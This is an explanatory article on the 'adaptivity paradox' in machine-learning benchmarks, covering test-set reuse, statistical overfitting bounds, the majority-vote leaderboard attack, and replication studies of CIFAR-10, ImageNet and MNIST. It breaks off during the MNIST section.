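# Why benchmarks do not go stale as they saturate: the evidence and the proposed explanations

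## What would it mean for a benchmark to go stale?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a task with a fixed set of test examples and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model is a program that learns from examples. After enough labelled photographs of cats and dogs, for instance, it can label new ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the modern practice to the late 1980s. By then DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had funded many artificial intelligence projects on the basis of grand promises, and it wanted a way to tell whether researchers were making progress. It set them concrete tasks with shared data and scored their programs on examples it had held back, a method that most of machine learning now uses.

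A benchmark is stale when a higher score on it no longer predicts better performance on fresh data, meaning new examples of the same task that no one has used to choose or tune a model. Researchers tend to keep the same test examples for years and choose each new model based on how earlier ones scored. In statistical theory, this can make the scores meaningless. That apparently did not happen on some of the most heavily used benchmarks, and there is no generally accepted explanation for why.

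### How a benchmark works

MNIST, for example, is a 1998 benchmark in which a model must name the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The data come in two fixed parts, a training set of 60,000 images and a test set, or holdout, of 10,000. Developers may use the training set however they like. They then run the finished model on the test images and report its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. A leaderboard ranks the models by accuracy.

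The score on those 10,000 digits matters as an estimate of how often the model would be right on an endless supply of further digits from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for a good estimate: the test examples are independent of the model, they are separate random draws from one source, and there are enough of them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* that an accuracy of 90% on 2,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of 88.6% to 91.3%, which more images would narrow.

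Independence is harder to keep. The textbook rule is to use the test set once, at the end. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, quotes two well-known warnings against reusing it. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook described "training on the testing data", which happens when a developer repeatedly refines a program based on tests on the same examples. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in the 2017 edition of their textbook, recommend keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

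A benchmark can go stale without anyone cheating. Suppose a team trains two variants of a model, scores both on the test set and keeps the higher scorer. The winner may be better or may have been lucky on these particular images, and usually both are partly true. The team then builds two variants of the winner and chooses again. Other teams read the paper and start from the published model, so they inherit the luck along with the improvement. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) traces the problem to the moment a team changes its model because of a score it has seen. From then on, the model depends on the test data, and its leaderboard score can keep rising while its true performance does not improve. Choosing models this way is called adaptive reuse. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score that comes from fitting the quirks of the reused test set and disappears on fresh data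 from the same source.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Much of the evidence on the effects of reuse comes from two image benchmarks, which researchers used with almost no regard for the textbook rule.

CIFAR-10, the smaller of the two, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Its makers paid students to pick out clear images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that other researchers had gathered by typing nouns into search engines. By 2017 it was the second most common dataset at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, behind MNIST. The website Papers With Code has counted more than 15,000 papers that report CIFAR-10 results, not including the many trial runs behind each paper.

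ImageNet is a repository of over 14 million labelled photographs, but in practice researchers use the name for a benchmark drawn from it for an annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they took photographs from Flickr and other search engines, hired crowd workers to check the labels, and settled on 1,000 categories. The categories include 118 breeds of dog, partly because researchers wanted to make progress on telling apart classes that look alike. The version in general use has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to ImageNet.

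ImageNet's organisers withheld the labels of the test images, and entrants from more than fifty institutions sent their predictions to a server for scoring. But the validation set, which was meant for tuning, was more convenient. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out that most papers both developed and tested their models on it, so for most purposes it serves as the test set. They also think CIFAR-10 has probably had heavier tuning, since ImageNet experiments needed more computing power than many groups had.

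### Five different troubles

People mean different things when they call a benchmark "broken" or "used up", and only some of these amount to staleness. In an invented example, a bird benchmark has 10,000 test photographs, and five teams publish models A to E on it, one a year. The table gives the models' published scores and, for four separate scenarios, the scores they would get on other photographs (all figures are percentages).

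| Model | Published score | Adaptive overfitting: fresh photographs, same source | Distribution shift: photographs from a new source | Contamination of D: fresh photographs, same source | Wrong ability: birds on plain backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 66 | 80 | 41 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 72 | 85 | 43 |
| C | 90 | 88 | 79 | 90 | 40 |
| D | 92 | 88 | 82 | 84 | 42 |
| E | 94 | 87 | 85 | 94 | 41 |

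**Adaptive overfitting.** The later teams tried hundreds of variants and kept whatever scored best. Most of the gains up to C are real. After that, published scores rise another four points while accuracy on fresh photographs does not improve, so the benchmark has gone stale. The leaderboard alone would not reveal this. The benchmark is not saturated, however, because the best model still gets 6% of the photographs wrong, and the two-point gap between D and E is well outside the margin of chance, which is under one point for 10,000 photographs.

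In a **distribution shift**, the new photographs come from a different source, say phone snapshots instead of pictures from hobbyists' websites. Every model loses between 9 and 14 points, but the models' ranking stays the same. The scores fall because the new photographs are harder, not because any team has overfitted.

These two scenarios are easy to mix up, because in both of them model E does much worse on new photographs than on old ones. Recht and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, split such a rise in error into three parts:

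*error on new test set − error on old test set =*
*(true error on old source − error on old test set)*
*+ (true error on new source − true error on old source)*
*+ (error on new test set − true error on new source)*

The bracketed terms are, in order, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and ordinary sampling error. "True error" means the error on an unlimited supply of examples. Because the true errors are unknown, we can't distinguish the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single model. Comparing many models from different years helps, because later models have had more chances to adapt to the test set. If adaptive overfitting is at work, they should lose the most on new data. In the overfitting column, the losses from A to E are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 7 points; in the shift column, they are 14, 13, 11, 10 and 9. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if reuse of the test set had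 inflated every score by about the same amount, the losses would show no trend and the overfitting would look like distribution shift.

**Contamination.** The makers of D trained it on a large web crawl that included many of the test photographs with the species named underneath, so D can partly recall the answers. On fresh photographs it drops from second place to fourth, while the other four models score as before. As with adaptive overfitting, the excess score vanishes on fresh data. But contamination puts test examples into the training data, whereas adaptive reuse leaks only the scores back to the developer. Contamination can also spoil the first evaluation on a new test set. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn that building a benchmark from existing material raises the risk of contamination.

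**A test of the wrong ability.** Photographers take ducks on water and woodpeckers on tree trunks, and in this scenario the models have learned to identify the birds from the scenery. New photographs from the same source contain the same scenery, so every published score holds up. The benchmark is therefore not stale by the definition above, but the plain backgrounds show that it doesn't test the ability to recognise birds. This problem is usually called a lack of construct validity. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

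Birds on plain backgrounds are, in a sense, just another distribution shift. Whether the shift matters depends on the claim someone uses the score to support. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the interpretation, not of the test. On that view, the bird scores are good evidence about photographs like those in the test but poor evidence about recognising birds in general.

**Saturation** appears in a later year of the same leaderboard, when five newer models score 99.1, 99.2, 99.2, 99.3 and 99.3%. At these scores, chance alone can move the difference between two models by about a quarter of a point, so the test cannot separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the ceiling. If the models had bunched together at 60%, they would call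 it stagnation, which better models may still end. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models match human performance, because models at that level can still differ measurably.

Now suppose the five newer models also get about 99% on fresh photographs, well ahead of A to E. Then the benchmark is saturated but not stale. The climb to 99% would be real progress, and a lead of a tenth of a point at the top would still be evidence, though weak, that one model is better than another. MNIST is at about this stage. The best methods score roughly 99.87%, and researchers consider it solved. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral, because if the test was valid, it may just mean that models have mastered the task. The mistake is to read differences of a tenth of a point as progress, which is easy to do when only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty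 estimates or statistical tests.

### Level and ranking

A leaderboard shows each model's level, which is the score itself (model E gets 94% right), and the ranking of the models by score. Either can be wrong while the other is right. Under distribution shift, every level on the bird benchmark is wrong but the ranking is right. When the benchmark is saturated, a score of 99.2% may be an excellent estimate of how a model will do on fresh photographs, even though the order of the top five models is close to random.

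Which failure matters depends on the user. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe to rely on needs to know its level of accuracy on the hospital's own patients. An engineer choosing between two designs can tolerate a level that is off by ten points as long as the better design still scores higher. *Datasets* argues that a sentence like "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" is not a meaningful scientific claim, because the number is so sensitive to the choice of images. According to the chapter, the useful knowledge a leaderboard offers is how models perform relative to one another.

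A benchmark goes stale when it no longer ranks models correctly. If every model's score is ten points too high, the scores are a poor measure of how capable the models are, but the benchmark is not stale because the ranking is unchanged.

### The puzzle

The best-known statement of the puzzle is an essay by Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, published by both the institute and SIAM News. Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." He argues that they came from common sense rather than scientific principle, and that what theory supported them no longer applied once people saw how researchers actually used them. Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone.

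Hardt uses "worked" to mean, first, that ImageNet supported real improvements in models for nearly a decade under fierce competition. Tests of old models on newly collected images give more direct evidence, since the scores fell but the ranking hardly changed. Hardt admits that he is judging in hindsight, and that the field avoided the consequences of neglecting method mostly by luck. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the institute's page on his group's research, still treats it as unclear why benchmarks should give reliable rankings after such heavy incremental use.

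"Benchmarks do not go stale" is an empirical generalisation with a limited range. The clearest support comes from image classification in the years when everyone trained on the same fixed training set. Even there, Recht and colleagues claim only to have ruled out the most dangerous form of adaptive overfitting. A ranking that holds on fresh data may also fail on a different benchmark. In the 1990s, support vector machines kept pace with neural networks on handwritten digits, which helped to turn researchers away from neural networks. Neural networks later proved far better on ImageNet. Hardt does not extend the generalisation to language models. Developers train these on huge crawls of the web, so an outsider cannot know which models have already been trained on the test questions or others like them. And on the popular benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak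 models can change the order at the top.

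## How much overfitting does statistical theory allow?

Statistical theory allows more overfitting when researchers use earlier scores to choose their models. If they choose a thousand models before seeing any scores, a test set of 10,000 examples will almost certainly measure every model's accuracy to within two or three percentage points. When earlier scores guide the choice, a model that only guesses can, in the worst case, get a score on that test set ten points above its true accuracy.

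### Models chosen in advance

Start with a single model and n test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the chance that the model's score differs from its true accuracy on an unlimited supply of examples by more than a margin ε:

*P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)*

For 10,000 examples and a margin of two points (ε = 0.02), the right-hand side is about 0.0007, or 1 in 1,500. The inequality holds for any model and any source of data, as long as the test examples are independent draws and had no influence on the choice of model.

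A benchmark scores many models, and each one is another chance for the test set to mislead. The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not they are related, so the models may even be near-copies of each other. For k models, as Blum and Hardt (2015) set out in *The Ladder*, this gives

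*P(any of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)*

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of error one will accept, and solving for the margin gives

*ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )*

With n = 10,000, k = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000), about 10.6, and ε is 0.023. So with 95% probability, all thousand scores are within 2.3 points of their true values, and any model that leads another by more than 4.6 points really is better.

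The number of models has little effect on the margin needed. One model would need a margin of 1.4 points, and a million would need 3.0. Each extra model adds only a tiny probability of error, and a slightly wider margin greatly reduces all of these probabilities. With a margin of five points, the same 10,000 examples would be enough to test about 10²⁰ models.

### Why the argument fails when scores guide the choice

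Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that is fixed before the test set is randomly drawn. A model could store the right answers to the 10,000 test examples and guess on everything else. Before the test set existed, someone could have written this model only by coincidence, which the inequality correctly treats as very improbable, but anyone who has learned the answers can write it easily. A researcher who has seen only some scores is in between, because each score reveals a little about the answers.

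One can rescue the argument by counting every model that the researcher might have submitted, including those that she would have tried only if the scores had come out differently. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) pictures these as a tree. The first model is the root. It can get anything from 0 to n examples right, which makes n + 1 possible scores, and the researcher may respond to each with a different second model. Each of those again has n + 1 possible scores, and so on. After k rounds the tree holds at most (n + 1)ᵏ models. The tree depends on how the researcher would react to each score, but not on which test examples she happened to get, so the union bound applies to all the models in it. Putting (n + 1)ᵏ in place of k gives

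*ε ≈ √( k·ln(n + 1) / (2n) )*

The number of rounds is now outside the logarithm, so the margin grows much faster as rounds are added. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 rounds, the margin is 68 points, which is too wide to be useful. A margin of five points is guaranteed for only five rounds, because 10,001⁵ is already about 10²⁰.

This bound may be so loose only because it counts every branch of the tree, including the many that no researcher would follow. Showing that reuse can do this much damage requires an example in which it does.

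### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt supply one. Suppose the benchmark has two classes, cats and dogs, and 10,000 test pictures. The attacker knows nothing about cats or dogs and sees only scores. In a slightly strengthened version, the attack goes like this:

1. Make 1,000 models, each of which assigns every possible picture to a class by the toss of a coin.
2. Submit them all and note the scores, which will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point.
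3. Reverse every answer of each model that scored below 50%, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%.
4. Submit a final model that labels each picture by a majority vote of the 1,000.

After step 3 the models score 50.4% on average, so a typical test picture gets about 504 right votes out of 1,000. The number of right votes varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of about 16, so the average surplus of 4 votes is a quarter of a standard deviation. This is enough for the majority vote to be right on 60% of the pictures. Reversing a random guess leaves it random, so the final model gets 50% on fresh pictures. On the test set, though, it would rank above any honestly trained model with a true accuracy of 58%.

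In Blum and Hardt's original version, the attacker discards the low-scoring submissions instead of reversing their predictions. The final vote then combines about 500 submissions and scores about 57%.

The growth of the error follows from the same arithmetic. On a test set of n examples, each model's score typically differs from its true accuracy by an amount proportional to 1/√n, because averages over more examples vary less. Adding up the votes of k submissions gives a surplus of right votes proportional to k/√n, while the random scatter in the vote grows only as √k. While the gap between score and true accuracy is small, it is proportional to the ratio of the two, √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double the gap and a test set four times as large halves it.

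If the attacker had kept only the best of the 1,000 random models, it would have scored about 51.6%. The best score among k random models rises very slowly with k, roughly as the square root of log k. The vote scores much higher because it combines the small amounts of luck from all the models. The table compares the attack with the union bound for 10,000 test examples.

| Number of models | Chosen in advance: margin that covers every score with 95% probability (points) | Majority-vote attack: final score minus true accuracy (points) |
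|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 28.8 |

The attack uses very little adaptivity. The attacker can write down all 1,000 random models before seeing any score, so the union bound covers them and their scores are accurate. Only the final model depends on the results, and it depends only on whether each submission scored above half. With 1,000 such yes-or-no results, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible final models, and for that many models the union bound gives a margin of 19 points. The attack overfits by ten points, so the bound from the tree argument may be loose, but not by much.

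Blum and Hardt also ran the attack in a simulation of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle used part of the test labels for a public leaderboard during the contest and the rest for the final ranking. In the simulation, 4,000 labels were used for the leaderboard and 8,000 were held back. The attack's public score kept improving with more submissions, while its performance on the held-back labels stayed at chance. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent the attack, which still works when every score is off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of leaderboard labels, or 1.6 percentage points here.

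An attacker who can see the test pictures and submit any labels for them can overfit even more. He submits a set of answers, then changes one at a time and sees whether the score rises or falls. With 10,000 pictures, he knows every label after 10,001 submissions and can score 100%. The optimal strategy needs fewer submissions, a number proportional to n/log n for n pictures. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) traces this strategy back to a 1963 result by Erdős and Rényi.

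### How large would the test set have to be?

Around 2014, computer scientists began to study the general form of this problem, which they called adaptive data analysis. In their setting, a host holds n random examples from some source, and an analyst asks k questions about the source, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. Each answer is an average, such as the share of examples on which a given model is right, and must be within α of the true average for the source. The host may add noise to its answers or withhold some information instead of reporting the plain average over its n examples.

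*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) compares the test set sizes needed. The table leaves out constants and smaller factors. Its last column shows how much larger the test set must be when the number of questions rises from a thousand to a million.

| Questions | Answers | Examples needed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Plain averages | log(k)/α² | 2 times |
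| Adaptive | Plain averages | k/α² | 1,000 times |
| Adaptive | Averages with added noise | √k/α² | about 32 times |

The middle row applies to ordinary benchmarks, because they report plain averages. The third row goes back to Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), whose paper founded the field. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* showed that a host can answer far more questions if it deliberately makes each answer slightly less exact. In the cat-and-dog attack, adding random noise with a standard deviation of three points to every score would cut the final model's result from 60% to about 51.7%, because the noise would mostly hide which coin-tossing models had been lucky.

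The general method uses differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. A differentially private host adds enough randomness to its answers that replacing any single example would barely change their probabilities. The analyst's next question can therefore depend only slightly on any particular example, however she uses the answers. Dwork and colleagues proved that questions chosen in this way have nearly the same average on the test set as on the source. Their noisy method needed √k/α²·⁵ examples, which Bassily and colleagues improved to √k/α². Another method from Dwork and colleagues needs about r·log(k)/α² examples, where r is the number of rounds of adaptivity, so an analyst who seldom changes course in response to the answers can ask many more questions with few additional examples.

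*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) was the first to show that a cleverer host could not get back to log(k). It proved that no host with realistic computing power can stay accurate on more than about n³ adaptive questions. The proof uses a fingerprinting code, a tool against film piracy. A studio hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, arranged so that even if several customers splice their copies together, the studio can trace at least one of them. In the proof, every possible example is a customer, the examples in the hidden test set are the pirates, and the host's answers are the pirated film. With about n² well-chosen questions, the analyst can identify one example in the test set. The analyst then leaves that example out of its questions and repeats the process until it knows nearly the whole test set. It can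 then easily find a question that the host will get wrong.

*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) uses a code that adapts as it catches each pirate, and so needs only about n² questions. Therefore n examples cannot support more than about n² questions, which means that k questions need at least about √k examples. The noisy methods achieve this rate. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) proves that the number of examples must be at least of order √k/α, where α is the margin, even for hosts whose answers need to be right only about the source, not their own sample. For a fixed margin of 0.1, *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) gives about √k as both the number of examples required and the number the best efficient method uses.

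These lower bounds assume, as does most of cryptography, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). They also require the data to have enough attributes. If only a few different examples were possible, a large test set would contain them all in the right proportions, and answers computed from it would be accurate for every question. Dwork and colleagues showed that a host with unlimited computing time can sometimes answer exponentially many adaptive questions, but Steinke and Ullman proved that even unlimited computing time is not enough once the number of attributes reaches the order of n².

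### What a determined analyst could do

All of these results describe worst cases, so they don't measure how much ordinary researchers overfit. A guarantee must hold for every analyst, including one who is trying to overfit, and a lower bound needs only one analyst who succeeds.

Elder (2016) makes a sharper objection in *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis*, arguing that the √k lower bounds depend on "wildly asymmetric scenarios" that do not occur in typical applications. In Steinke and Ullman's proof, for instance, the analyst knows the source of the data completely and the host does not. A researcher with that knowledge would not need a benchmark. Elder also studied a version in which both sides start with the same information, and still found difficulties when questions are slightly correlated. His objection does not apply to the majority-vote attack, since that attacker knows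 nothing about the data and needs only exact scores, which most leaderboards provide.

The attack somewhat resembles normal practice. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* compares it to ensembling, a common way to improve accuracy by combining the predictions of several models. Dwork and colleagues give a similar example in which a well-meaning analyst checks whether each of many attributes has a positive or negative average in her data, then adds the attributes up with the matching signs. This is a natural thing to try, but if the attributes are pure noise, she will still seem to have found a pattern, and its apparent strength grows as the square root of the ratio of attributes to examples. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the same six researchers simulated an analyst who used a holdout set first to select variables and then to test the finished classifier.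 The holdout score was too high, and the usual remedies of cross-validation and bootstrapping, which reuse the data in different splits or samples, would not have helped. A holdout that added noise to its answers avoided the problem.

Blum and Hardt found little such overfitting in a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. Two hundred teams had made 1,785 usable submissions against 3,600 public test examples, but the differences between public and final scores were generally no larger than chance would produce. On a two-class test of that size, the majority-vote attack could have raised the score of a model that guesses at random to about 71%. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues had thought that such overfitting was already visible in practice, and cited Kaggle contests in which public scores had turned out too high.

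The contrast is starker for CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images and appears in more than 15,000 papers. If researchers had fixed one model per paper in advance, the union bound would put every score within 2.6 points of the truth. They did not, and the worst-case guarantee for adaptive choices covers only five models, even at a margin of five points. Feldman and colleagues reason that if this pessimistic bound described normal practice, test sets would be much less useful than they are. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) call the contrast between theory and experience the "adaptivity paradox" and leave open how often ordinary development runs into the worst case.

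If researchers could only ever have arrived at N different models, the margin is √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)), however many rounds they took. This can explain why benchmarks survive reuse only if N is vastly smaller than (n + 1)ᵏ in practice. It might be smaller because researchers respond only to clear improvements. A leaderboard rule called the Ladder would force them to do so, although Allouah and Duchi find that this protects less when a leaderboard ranks models by many criteria. Alternatively, researchers' methods might have short descriptions, and there are comparatively few of those. Either explanation has to rest on facts about how researchers work, because the theory alone permits the attack.

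## What happened when old models were scored on new data?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers rebuilt or recovered test sets for four heavily used benchmarks: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST and the reading test SQuAD. Existing models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new examples than on the old ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and only slightly lower for MNIST and SQuAD. The ranking of the models hardly changed on any of the four.

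### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the cleanest experiment, the makers of a benchmark would have split their test examples at random, published one half and hidden the other for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden half for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they collected new images by repeating the original makers' steps.

For CIFAR-10, the team went back to Tiny Images, where each picture is labelled with the search word that found it. The new test set needed a similar mix of search words, because the most common one in CIFAR-10's airplane class is "stealth bomber" and a set full of airliners would have been a different test. The team used the 25 most common words in each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset. One author took the role of the student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates using the original instruction sheet. Another took the role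 of the supervising researcher and removed the doubtful ones. From the rest they drew about 2,000 pictures, keeping the original proportions of search words and removing near-copies of old images. They ran no models until the set was final, so that model results could not influence the choice of pictures.

For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied nearly all the validation images, mostly for photographs from the year after the original collection ended. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet. This gave 208,145 candidates. Crowd workers looked at 48 images at a time and ticked those that showed the target class. The researchers then chose ten images for each of the 1,000 classes and checked every one by hand. When they noticed that about half of their great white shark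 images showed statues or museum models, a larger share than in the original, they replaced some of them with images of live sharks.

The first version of the study, in 2018, covered 30 CIFAR-10 models. The 2019 version covered 34, along with more than 60 ImageNet models. The table shows a selection, with accuracies in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Old images | New images | Fall (points) | Old rank | New rank |
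|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 6 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | DARC | 96.6 | 89.5 | 7.1 | 12 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (smallest) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 | 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
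| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and, for the neural networks on ImageNet, by roughly 11 to 14. On a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses, the best ImageNet model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 competition had scored 89% on the old images, so the drop was about as large as the gain from five years of progress.

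The models' ranking held up much better than their scores. On CIFAR-10, 13 of the 34 models kept the same rank and none moved by more than four places. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.98, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Most of the moves were among models that were nearly tied. The models ranked 5th to 16th on the old images scored within 1.4 points of one another, and each score on 2,000 new images is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way.

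### Why overfitting is an unlikely cause

Recht and colleagues split a rise in error into three parts, of which sampling error is the easiest to rule out. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, even a 99.99% confidence interval extends only two points either way, and the models' accuracy fell by more than ten points.

That leaves the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap. The newest models' lead over older ones grew on the new CIFAR-10 images, whereas it should have shrunk or vanished if adaptive overfitting had caused the fall. Shake-Shake with Cutout led ResNet-110 by 3.6 points on the old images and 7.8 on the new ones. Across the models, each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. Every model's score fell, whatever its age, as one would expect if the new images are harder. This includes the random-feature models,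 which represent the best approach to CIFAR-10 before convolutional networks.

Even very small gains on the old test set sometimes turned out to be real. Cutout, a technique that hides part of each training image, had raised one Shake-Shake network's accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points on the old images, or 12 images out of 10,000. Recht and colleagues found in 2018 that it added about 1.5 points on the new images. That is only about 30 images out of 2,000, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

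Whether later models lost less depends on how one measures the loss. The error of the best CIFAR-10 model rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, almost tripling, while the error of the weakest rose from 16.7% to 32.1%, which is less than double. The best model, the newer of the two, therefore lost less in percentage points but more relative to its original error. The ranking is the same by either measure, so it is safer evidence than the size of the loss.

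Overfitting that inflates every score by the same amount would not change the models' ranking, but another experiment by Recht and colleagues gives evidence about it. They moved CIFAR-10's test images into the training set, held out 10,000 of the old training images instead, and retrained three models. They did this five times, with different held-out images each time. Developers had never used these images to compare models. If years of reuse had raised every official score by several points, the models should have done worse on the held-out images than on the official test set. The table shows that they did not (accuracies in percent).

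| Model | Official test images | Five held-out sets of training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-15 | 93.6 | 93.5 to 94.0 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7 | 96.0 to 96.5 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 97.2 to 97.4 | 93.0 |

The same experiment with one ImageNet model gave 92.5% accuracy on the official validation images and 92.6% on each of the five held-out sets, but only 84.7% on the new images. These scores count an answer as correct if any of the model's five guesses is right. The experiment is good evidence against a large constant inflation of scores, though it covers only four models. Another limitation is that the training images may also have influenced the models' design, because developers adjust their settings to reach high accuracy on them.

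The team looked for other causes of the fall on CIFAR-10 and found only small ones. About 800 of the original test images were near-copies of training images, which made the old test slightly too easy, but this explains only 0.6 of the 8 points a typical model lost. Retuning a model for the new images recovered half a point. When nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest, they did about as well on the new ones as on the old. A network trained to tell old images from new ones was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. So the new images are harder for models in a way that neither people nor a network could easily detect.

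### How the choice of images lowered ImageNet scores

On ImageNet, much of the difference came from how often crowd workers ticked each image. At least ten workers saw each candidate, and Recht and colleagues defined an image's selection frequency as the share who ticked it. A low frequency suggests a confusing picture or a doubtful label. They included some of the original validation images in the same grids, and workers ticked these 71% of the time on average. The main new test set matched the original images' selection frequencies class by class. For comparison, the team built two easier sets from the same candidates.

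| How the team chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the original | 73% | −11.8 |
| Any image that at least 70% of workers ticked | 85% | −3.2 |
| The images that workers ticked most often | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. That is about as large as the range of scores among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. A fall of 11.8 points is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless the new images are exactly as difficult as the old ones.

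The new images were probably harder than the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the matching itself made the new set harder. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the measured selection frequency, the share who ticked it, is noisy. Suppose eight of ten workers tick a picture. If it comes from a raw Flickr search, where most pictures are poor, it is likely to be a mediocre picture that got too many ticks by chance. If it comes from ImageNet, whose makers had already removed most of the poor pictures, it is more likely to be a good picture that got too few. Matching the two because both got eight ticks therefore tends to put a harder picture in the new set. Picking a model for its high test score causes a similar error, because part of the score may be luck.

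To test this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers look at each image. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% on the new measurements, and the supposedly matched ones 80.7%. They then repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' raw data, using five workers per image instead of ten. As expected, the noisier measurements gave a harder test set, and the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

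They then estimated how models would have scored on new images that truly matched the old ones. Reweighting the images by the new measurements cut the average fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, so they used a statistical model that allows for the noise and estimated the remaining fall at 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. This remainder could include adaptive overfitting, but it could also come from differences they did not model. For example, the original images had passed two rounds of human judgement several years apart, while the new ones had passed only one.

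The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. With it, each point gained on the old ImageNet images goes with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new ones, down from 1.13, so later models may not have gained anything extra on the new images. They still kept their full lead over earlier models, which they would have partly lost if it had come from overfitting. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the researchers picked the images themselves.

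### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST offers a tighter comparison because its makers also collected a second test set. In 1994 they prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow, and then lost the other 50,000. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, set out to recover the lost digits from NIST, the larger collection of handwriting from which MNIST comes.

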